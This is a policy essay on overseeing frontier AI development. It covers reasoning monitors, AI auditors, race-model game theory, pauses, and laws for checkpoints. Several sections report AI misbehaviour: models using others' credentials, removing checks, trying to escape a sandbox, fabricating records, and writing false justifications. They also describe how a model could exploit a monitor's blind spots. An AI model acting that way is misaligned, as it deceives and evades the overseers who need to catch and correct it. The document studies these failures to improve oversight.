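Under this plan, developers approach a perplexity limit by making better base models, but better base models need to write down less of their reasoning. Existing monitors therefore have less to examine as developers near the limit. To pass it, developers would need a method that works without the written reasoning, perhaps by reading the model's internal activity. If no such method is found, they will either stop indefinitely at the threshold or lower the standard.

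Monitorability also doesn't prove that a model is safe. A perfectly readable model may still have harmful aims, and a monitor that catches misconduct in a sandboxed test may be too slow once the model is in use. As with other tests for dangerous abilities, a model that fails to evade the monitors in adversarial tests might succeed with prompting or training the testers didn't try. Monitorability is still a sensible first criterion, because without it reviewers have to take much more on trust.

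### AI systems as reviewers

If people can't follow a capable model unaided, developers can give them other models to help. Those models can check far more output than a human team could read. OpenAI's classifiers check every token from the models they monitor, and when the company released Astra, it extended monitoring for misalignment to all external use of the model with tools.

AI can also search for faults more actively. OpenAI gives auditing agents large amounts of computation and has them try to provoke misbehaviour. The agents found models that used someone else's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in the way, tried to leave a sandbox to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. Reviewers can then examine each case themselves, which is easier than judging the model as a whole. Because the agents look for the worst behaviour they can find,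 their findings don't show how often it occurs in normal use.

The UK AI Security Institute measured how often GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as a monitor, missed violations committed by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor failed to flag 19% of the records containing violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the model's full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). The documentation does not give the number of records or explain the difference. The written reasoning may have contained plausible excuses for actions that looked suspicious on their own.

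In April 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions and checked whether the models admitted using them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time when it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, the models often wrote false justifications. Silence about a hint is weaker evidence of deception than it seems, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed that a hint can influence a model's written reasoning without being mentioned in it. False justifications are more worrying because they give reviewers a reason to stop checking.

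In other experiments, though, reading the reasoning exposed problems that monitors missed when they were given only actions. A developer can get some of both benefits by running two monitors, one given only actions and one given everything, and investigating whatever either of them flags. On the institute's records, that pair would have missed at most 19%, because it could miss only what the actions-only monitor missed, but it would also raise more false alarms.

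Even the worse of these monitors catches more violations than sparse human checks do if violations are spread evenly across the records. A person who reads 5% of the records without mistakes finds 5% of the violations, while a monitor that reads every record and misses 51% of the violations finds 49%. The comparison fails for a model with information about what the monitor misses, because the model could confine its violations to those cases and the average detection rate would no longer predict how many are caught. Random human checks are harder to plan around, which is a good reason to keep them.

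The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. Yet OpenAI temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which the institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Using another company's model would reduce the risk of shared blind spots but not remove it, because developers train on similar text and copy each other's methods.

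### Persuasive errors

A reviewer can ask an AI system to explain its verdict, but a convincing explanation may be false. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation.

Unlike in a written conversation, experts doing technical review can take weeks and ask for more tests, so the study is most relevant when reviewers question a model in writing or read a safety case that a model drafted. A more persuasive system is not necessarily better at defending false claims than true ones, but its persuasiveness can still make review less reliable. If a system convinces reviewers 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, their agreement gives no information about whether it is right. A less persuasive system that convinces them 80% of the time when right and 30% when wrong is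 much more useful.

Reviewers can protect themselves by checking each claim in a model's argument and giving no weight to how convincing it sounds. They might ask for code they can run, a record they can inspect, or a prediction that a new test could refute. If a claim can't be checked in any such way, they should record it as an assumption. A second model can argue the other side, but it shouldn't share the first model's incentives to gain approval.

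### What a sign-off can certify

A sign-off can certify that people ran stated tests on a particular set of weights, with a stated amount of effort to draw out the model's abilities. An outsider with access can repeat the tests and compare the results. This rules out problems such as testing an earlier copy of the model or leaving failures unreported.

Reviewers can also certify that known faults were absent, or rarer than a stated rate, under the test conditions. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 covers agents that get round restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or follow unauthorised requests from other agents. The number of trials limits how strong the claim can be. If n independent trials produce no failures, reviewers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 54,000 tasks without a failure, that limit is one in 18,000, so a model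 that handled 10 million similar tasks a day could still fail more than 500 times daily. To show that a failure happens less than once in a billion tasks, reviewers would need about three billion trials without a failure, and the result would apply only to tasks like the ones they tested.

Safeguards are easier to certify than a model's intentions. People can cut a network connection and confirm that nothing gets through, plant a violation and time the alert, or order a shutdown and see how long it takes. The results cover only the attacks they tried, and a more capable model may find another, so the certificate should state how strong an attacker the tests represented.

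Reviewers cannot certify that a model has no unknown faults, or that it would behave well if it had a real chance to escape human control. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and that its evaluations are proxies. Reviewers may still decide to go ahead, because they judge the risk worth taking or believe the safeguards would hold even if the model were badly misaligned. They should then record that judgement, and the names of the people who made it, separately from the test results. The approval should lapse when the weights, tools or permissions change enough to affect the evidence, and it should not carry over to the model's successor.

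## What happens when competitors do not stop

While reviewers decide whether to approve a model, rival developers keep training theirs. A developer that fears losing its lead therefore has a reason to shorten or skip the review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and worsen the risks of AI. Researchers had expressed the same worry in a mathematical model in 2013.

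### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s or causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

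A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / µ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. At equilibrium the two are equal:

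s = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

Safety falls as more teams join the race. Each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own recklessness, but it still gains as much from cutting corners.

If every team knows every other team's capability, the result depends on the lead, ∆, which is the gap between the best team and the second best. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − ∆. That is worthwhile only if s − ∆ is greater than s × (1 − e), the value of letting the leader win. The highest safety level the leader can choose without inviting a challenge is therefore:

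s = ∆ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity reduces that to 40%.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 2. At that value, dropping every precaution is worth half the largest possible difference in capability.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
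|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that it is always safest for teams not to know their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close.

Adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

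### Where the model no longer fits

The model has one race and one winner, but in 2026 the leading companies released new AI models every few months and kept competing afterwards. OpenAI says it wants an ecosystem in which many companies can succeed, according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. President Trump took the opposite view, that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). If Trump is wrong, losing the lead once matters much less than the model implies, but the pressure to compete never ends.

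In the race model, only the winner can cause a disaster. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A developer in third place could have a similar accident, so staying ahead of a careless rival doesn't prevent that rival from doing harm.

Another assumption of the model is that precautions always slow development. Many do, but carelessness can cause delays too. The break-in, for example, led OpenAI to pause RL for two weeks. Amodei argues that safety can also help a company compete. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is the core of what Amodei calls a "race to the top". It probably works best for practices that recruits and customers can see, and a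 long internal review may not be one of them.

Unlike the teams in the model, real developers don't know their own chance of causing a disaster. They disagree widely about it, so the most optimistic developer may take the fewest precautions without considering itself reckless.

The finding about information concerns knowledge of capabilities, such as the perplexity figures OpenAI has decided to publish. Knowledge of safeguards could have the opposite effect, because a developer that can see its rivals stopping has less reason to hurry. OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements between teams require.

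The model's central mechanism still applies wherever a precaution actually slows development and developers care who is ahead. Its strength depends on the size of the leads.

### How long a lead lasts

Among American developers, leads seem to last months at most. In October 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had a "several-month model lead" when it first built its Mythos models in February (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). OpenAI overtook Anthropic's top score on the ARC-AGI-3 test in less than six weeks. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judged that Anthropic fell behind in practical quality over the summer and clearly had the best product again after releasing Opus 5.5 in September.

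This evidence is thin, since it consists of a chief executive's estimate, one benchmark and one commentator's opinion, and it mostly concerns released models. The lead that matters for safety also depends on models a company has not released. For example, an outsider comparing products on general sale in the spring would have missed Mythos.

The gap between countries is larger. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind American ones. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with publicly available weights, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had Mythos-class models and four months after their general release. The comparison covers only one skill, but it is a dangerous one, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

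### What stops take from a 90-day lead

Suppose a developer is 90 days ahead of a rival that never stops. If the developer makes no progress during a stop, two 42-day stops use up 84 days of the lead, as do six 14-day stops. One more stop of either length puts the rival ahead.

As with waiting periods, the loss is smaller if the leader's research continues during the stop. It is smaller still if the rival depends on the leader's releases, because a delay to the leader then delays the rival too. For a stop of W days:

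lead lost = W × (1 − r) × (1 − f)

Here r is the leader's research speed during the stop, as a share of its normal speed, and f is the share of the leader's delay that the rival also suffers. The table shows how many stops a 90-day lead would cover.

| During each stop | Lead lost in 42 days | 42-day stops covered | 14-day stops covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's research halts, rival unaffected | 42 days | 2.1 | 6.4 |
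| Leader works at half speed, rival unaffected | 21 days | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| Leader works at 80% speed, rival unaffected | 8.4 days | 10.7 | 32.1 |
| Leader's research halts, rival suffers half the delay | 21 days | 4.3 | 12.9 |
| Leader works at half speed, rival suffers half the delay | 10.5 days | 8.6 | 25.7 |

A faster developer also rebuilds its lead between stops. If it normally gains 10 days on its competitors each quarter, it can lose 40 days a year to stops and end the year with the same lead it started with.

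ChinaTalk gives reasons to think that f is substantial for Chinese developers. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and use techniques that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind American companies instead of six or seven.

If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would probably slow down too, though by less, because they would have fewer advances to copy. Copying helps a follower less as it catches up, because a developer with an equally good model has little left to copy. Followers also benefit from stolen weights and from ideas that spread through blog posts and parties, and a stop would not necessarily end either.

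A leader that delays only its releases can continue its research at full speed. ChinaTalk gives the example of a six-month hold on new American models, which would deprive Chinese developers of about six months of new models to learn from. The true gap in capability would stay about the same and might even widen, although customers would see a smaller gap.

A limit on computing power would reduce a developer's lead more. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as assumed earlier, a developer that gave up half its computing power would fall about three months behind where it would have been, losing roughly half of a six-month lead. The loss would be somewhat larger in practice, since researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such limits would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

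American rivals do much more frontier research of their own, so their f is probably small, and their leads over one another are shorter. A cautious American company is therefore more likely to lose its place to another American company than to a Chinese one. The cautious company can also choose stops that shorten its lead only slightly. For instance, Anthropic's 14-day wait would take less than three days off its lead if research ran at 80% speed with the older model.

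### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have responded to this pressure partly by rewriting their promises. METR had already allowed for such an exception in its 2023 proposal.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that the rival's system would already have raised the risk to the world, so strict safeguards at OpenAI would prevent less harm. To lower them, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done so, announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

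The last condition keeps two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it still lets the least careful developer determine how far the others may lower their protections. If a rival had only a tenth of OpenAI's protections, OpenAI could in principle drop most of its own and still meet the condition, as long as it judged that the overall risk had not meaningfully risen.

In February 2026 Anthropic narrowed its promise to stop so that it applies only when the company has a significant lead, arguing that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. This closely follows the race model, in which the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. It also has the model's weakness, because the promise constrains Anthropic least when the race is closest. Developers overtake each other so often that the promise might not apply for much of the year.

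Critics doubted Anthropic's promises before it used this argument. In 2023 the company said it would define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level's protections without having published the full definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs, and questioned the value of a commitment that a company can withdraw without public scrutiny.

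A company that promises to slow down only if every rival does may never have to keep that promise. TechTrenches raised this objection in June 2026 to Anthropic's pledge to slow down if all its competitors did the same. One holdout would be enough to cancel the pledge. From Anthropic's October prospectus, thezvi concluded that the company would host embedded evaluators unilaterally but would pace its research only if the whole industry did. According to thezvi, the prospectus also presents recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

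The companies' actions in 2026 were less conditional than these documents suggest. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September without waiting for anyone, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run although OpenAI had made no matching promise. Even TechTrenches accepts that the November delay did not depend on rivals. These stops lasted weeks, so they show only that a developer will voluntarily give up a small part of its lead, and they did not test whether it would keep waiting as a rival overtook it.

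### What the companies say they lost

OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", NDTV Profit reports, but gives no figure. OpenAI had just released Astra, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after the pause began. Anthropic must have trained that model before then, so the pause can't explain its quality. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a likelier source of loss, because it left OpenAI without the successor it had planned for October while thezvi and others considered Opus 5.5 the best model available.

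In the October post that Constantin describes, Amodei said Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of its lead by holding back general release of its Mythos models until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the models. The delay was one of nine decisions that Amodei listed as commercially costly but good for safety. Another was to make safeguards against biological weapons so strict that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic.

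Amodei was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who had criticised Anthropic's response to the backlash over a leaked AI safety bill. Amodei's list was meant to defend the company's record, so he had a reason to stress its sacrifices. His claim is still plausible for lost sales, since a company with a five-month lead that held its model back for four months would have only one month on the market before competitors caught up. The claim is weaker for research, because Anthropic could use the model internally throughout.

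Anthropic's warning to investors about the cost of pauses is weaker evidence. It appears among about 94 pages of risk factors in the prospectus, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Risk factors describe what might go wrong, so the warning doesn't show that a pause has already cost Anthropic money.

thezvi puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than three months earlier. That growth was slow by the company's standards, and some of its training was on hold for part of the quarter. But thezvi offers other explanations for the slower growth, including Astra's quality, customers' dislike of several Claude models, concerns about how long Anthropic keeps users' data, and a possible summer dip in demand. The Mythos delay could even have raised the third-quarter figure by moving sales from spring to summer. Continued growth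 shows that Anthropic could afford the stops, but they may still have reduced its revenue, since nobody can observe what it would have earned without them.

The rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November is no better as a measure. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, and the price was already volatile, having dipped below its initial $83 the week before it reached $98.85, according to The Straits Times. The prospectus had disclosed the delay to pretraining five weeks earlier, so investors could already have allowed for it. OpenAI also called for shared limits on 30 November, which may have made investors less worried that Anthropic would be slowing down alone.

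Anthropic could certainly pay for a stop, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has also signed cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, so a stop that left chips idle would be expensive. The public evidence suggests that holding back finished models causes a modest commercial loss, but very little of it covers the cost of pausing training.

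### If the careful developer falls behind

The strongest reason not to stop alone is that a worse developer might take the lead. Whether that makes the world less safe depends heavily on how much worse that developer is.

Suppose a careful company has an 80% chance of keeping its lead if it doesn't stop and a 50% chance if it does. Stopping cuts the risk that its own model causes a disaster from 10% to 7%. If the rival leads, the risk is R. Assume, as the race model does, that only the leader's model is dangerous:

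- Without a stop, the total risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × R.
- With a stop, it is 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × R.

The total risk is the same with or without the stop when R, the rival's risk, is 15%. Against a rival with a 12% risk, stopping reduces the total from 10.4% to 9.5%. Against one with a 30% risk, it raises the total from 14% to 18.5%. The numbers are invented, but they show that the possibility of a rival getting ahead is not enough to justify continuing. The careful company has to believe that the rival is much more dangerous and that the stop makes losing to it much more likely.

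That case is hard to make about losing to another American company with similar safeguards. It is easier to make about China, which is the example companies usually use. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it, and that democracies already have a substantial lead in computing power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these factors, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that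 the United States would still control it.

How other developers respond matters as much as their safety record. In the race model, they can respond to a narrower lead only by cutting precautions, while in Amodei's account they copy the careful company. There is some evidence of copying. OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic's first policy, and promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators in September 2026. But when METR looked for conditions that would actually halt development, it found that companies had often copied the form without much of the substance.

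Lifland expects the most important response to come from a government, because the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks safety requires. The AI Futures Project therefore wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, development would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. Because the pause is meant to help start a negotiation, it should not be judged only by the days of lead lost. Whether China would respond as hoped is unknown.

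A careful company may also speed up the race. Amodei admits that being ahead lets Anthropic pull others towards better practices but "also accelerates the field". If followers learn from the leader's releases, a leader that slows down also slows them, until another company takes the lead and they learn from it instead. With another American developer only weeks or months behind, the benefit of slowing down would be small.

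In the race model, even a careful runner-up can add danger. With enmity at 1, a leader with a capability of 1.5 has a lead of 0.6 over a second team at 0.9. That lead lets it choose a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. A new team at 1.3 cuts the lead to 0.2 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%, although the newcomer never wins. But if everyone knows that the newcomer will always take full precautions, its score can't exceed 0.3. The leader can then ignore it, and the risk returns to 40%.

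An unconditional promise to stop can make a race safer even if the company that made it loses, because rivals no longer have to cut corners to stay ahead of that company. A promise that lapses when the race gets close doesn't remove that pressure. Anthropic's original pledge could have removed it only if rivals had believed the pledge, which is doubtful because the policy was voluntary and the company could rewrite it.

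## Rules that would make every developer stop

Unlike Anthropic's original pledge, a law would bind every developer, and no company could rewrite it when competition intensified. A developer that stopped for a review would know that its rivals had to stop at the same point. Regulators would need a way to check compliance, though, because a developer that could secretly skip a checkpoint would benefit most when everyone else obeyed.

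### When skipping a checkpoint pays

Suppose two developers, A and B, each reach a checkpoint and can either stop for review or skip it. If only one skips, it gains a lead worth 4 points and the other loses 4. Each skipped checkpoint also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, which lowers each developer's expected result by 3 points. The numbers are invented. In each cell, A's result comes first.

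| | B stops | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0, 0 | −7, +1 |
| A skips | +1, −7 | −6, −6 |

Each developer gains a point by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and end up with −6 each, although both would have been better off if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises only because the lead is worth more than the harm a developer expects from its own skipping. A developer that put the harm at 5 points instead of 3 would stop even if its rival didn't.

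A common rule adds a penalty for skipping a checkpoint, such as a fine or a forced delay that cancels the lead. If inspectors catch a skipped checkpoint with probability d and the penalty is F points, a developer gains from skipping only if d × F is less than 1. The penalty must therefore exceed 1 point if inspectors catch every case, and 10 points if they catch one in ten.

Suppose inspectors can see everything B does but A can cheat unseen. A skips and gets +1, while B obeys and gets −7, which is worse than the −6 it would get with no rule. B might still want the rule, depending on how likely it thinks A is to cheat. If that probability is x, B's expected score under the rule is −7x, so the rule is better for B as long as x is below 6/7, or 86%. If the lead were worth 20 points, that limit would fall to 26%. Companies that overtake each other every few months could therefore accept fairly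 unreliable inspection, but two governments that each expect the winner to dominate the other could not.

Among heads of AI companies, Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too, and Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards. Such statements are easy to make while no rule exists, so the companies' lobbying on actual bills is better evidence of what they want.

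### What the proposals would require

The signatories of the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked the US government to back international work on ways to control how fast automated AI development advances, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The letter would not require anything at a checkpoint. *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared a week later, tried to supply some of the missing tools.

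**Amodei's five principles.** The proposal of 30 November is the closest to a full checkpoint in law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, gives its terms in some detail:

1. Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out compulsory tests.
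3. Embedded evaluators would have access like an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve later ones.
5. The pace of development would depend on progress in safeguards. If a model's abilities passed set limits without matching improvements in safety and security, the authorities could block its training or deployment.

The fifth principle would change a developer's choices the most, because it could stop a run that the company wanted to continue and even halt development altogether. The waiting period only limits speed. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes Amodei calling this wait a "control rod" for the automation of AI research.

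Anthropic had already published a framework in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would require a risk report at least every six months and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, a system of ratings and assignments would match evaluators with developers. This would fix a weakness of current reviews, in which the developer chooses its reviewers.

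The bill that Anthropic privately offered lawmakers in October was much narrower. Under it, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A company spokesperson told AFP that the draft let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", as The Standard's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports. That description may be accurate, but the word "imminent" excludes most of the cases a checkpoint is meant to catch. For example, a half-trained model in a sandbox poses no imminent risk, even if finishing its training would be reckless.

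**OpenAI's shared standards.** On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and to show adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. OpenAI said it "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and A News reports that OpenAI called on other leading developers to make the same commitment. Such an agreement could stop training, but without an enforcer it carries no penalty, so both developers in the payoff table would still skip.

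OpenAI's earlier governance framework, from June, did give the government a role by proposing a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objected that the framework lists obligations that actually have to be met in sequence and leaves their prerequisites unstated. Any compulsory checkpoint has the same problem. A law can require outside tests from its first day, but if there are too few qualified testers, either development stops for lack of staff or the tests become a formality.

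**The AI Futures Project's options.** The project offers four ways to slow development within the United States:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
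3. A ban on using recent models for AI research. Companies might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A cap on risk, with outside assessors estimating the danger from each company's operations.

The project would use either the compute shares or the age limit, but not both. Under the compute shares, 5% of computing power would remain for making models more capable. The project assumes that useful discoveries from safety research would be worth another 5%.

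The nine-month limit is much stricter than Amodei's wait and affects the public differently. Customers would probably use a new model before the company's own researchers could, which would give society time to see what it can do. The limit has little effect if new models barely speed up research, so the project thinks people who doubt recursive self-improvement might accept it.

Only the risk cap relies on a judgement about safety, as a sign-off does. The other options slow a careful company as much as a careless one, while a cap gives a company a reason to choose safer designs even if they are ten times less efficient. But the cap is hard to set. In the project's example, a takeover by AI has a 75% chance at full speed, which good regulation could cut to about 40%. Over 18 months with three frontier companies, that works out at roughly 1% per company per month:

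1 − 0.99^54 = 42%

If development took 30 months instead, the same monthly cap would allow a total risk of 60%. A monthly limit therefore has to tighten as development slows, or the extra time could allow more total risk. The project calls 1% enormous compared with aviation, where regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

### What governments can stop today

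The EU AI Act gives regulators the clearest power over releases. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. It gives the Commission no clear power to halt a training run, and it may never apply to a model that an American company keeps for its own use.

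California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer commits in its framework to halt training under certain conditions and then carries on, the state can fine it up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic earned that much in about eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so F in the payoff table is tiny. Developers also write their own frameworks. thezvi observes that Anthropic wrote one for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, so the one the state enforces may not be the stricter of the two. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

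New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also rely on disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough. Amodei explained that safety advocates had focused on measures such as transparency laws while policymakers had little interest in anything stronger.

The Seoul commitments of 2024 contain the strongest written promise to stop. Signatory companies pledged "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. No authority enforces this pledge. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking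 its commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom.

| Instrument | Stop training? | Stop a release? | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No clear power | Yes, within the EU | Risk assessment and incident reports |
| SB 53 (California) | No, only fines for breaking the company's own framework | No, only the same fines | Disclosure |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | No | Disclosure |
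| SB 315 (Illinois) | No | No | Disclosure |
| Seoul commitments | Only if the company keeps its promise | Only if the company keeps its promise | Published thresholds |
| White House Accord | No | No | Internal controls and outside audit |
| US export controls | No clear power | Yes, but on disputed legal grounds | Licence |

The last row of the table comes from 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. The department lifted the controls 18 days later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s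 return*.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had got past Fable's safeguards and that the result could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said a tester had exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. No court or independent reviewer settled the dispute before the order took effect.

The legal basis was weak as well. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented. Under the export rules, a foreigner's access to controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export only if someone releases the technology to them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a person who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's weights or code. The order also cited a rule about military-intelligence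 users from certain countries, yet it covered foreign nationals of every country.

The episode shows that the US government can stop a released model within hours, but an order about who may use a model does not give the government power to halt its training. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could make companies slow down today with little preparation, though it accepts that some of its proposals might need approval from Congress.

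Congress may be more willing to pass such rules from January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects that they will be able to pass a bill but warns of a chilly response from the White House. President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

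### What an inspector could see

Large training runs are the easiest part to check because they occupy so many chips for so long. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. A trial of a new algorithm at 10^22 operations would need 29 chips for ten days, and an inspector monitoring the building's power use could not distinguish it from ordinary work. Researchers can also improve algorithms on paper, so much of the progress in algorithms could continue under a limit on large runs.

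Even large training runs could go unnoticed if records are imprecise. A company with a million chips and records accurate to within 1% could lose track of 10,000 of them. In 100 days, those chips could perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations, which may be enough to train a competitive model, given how little training many recent Claude models needed. Inspectors would need records for individual jobs as well as company totals.

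Under the AI Futures Project's proposals, auditors with extensive internal access would compare a company's claims about its chips with what the chips were doing. Whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh. Devices on the network could also measure the traffic between chips, and secure hardware could sign a record of the software it ran. A zero-knowledge proof would let a company prove a statement about a computation without revealing the computation. The project thinks auditors would be enough within one country. It also suggests that AI systems could do some of the auditing. A company can wipe their memory afterwards, which might ease the worry about trade secrets that has limited embedded evaluators.

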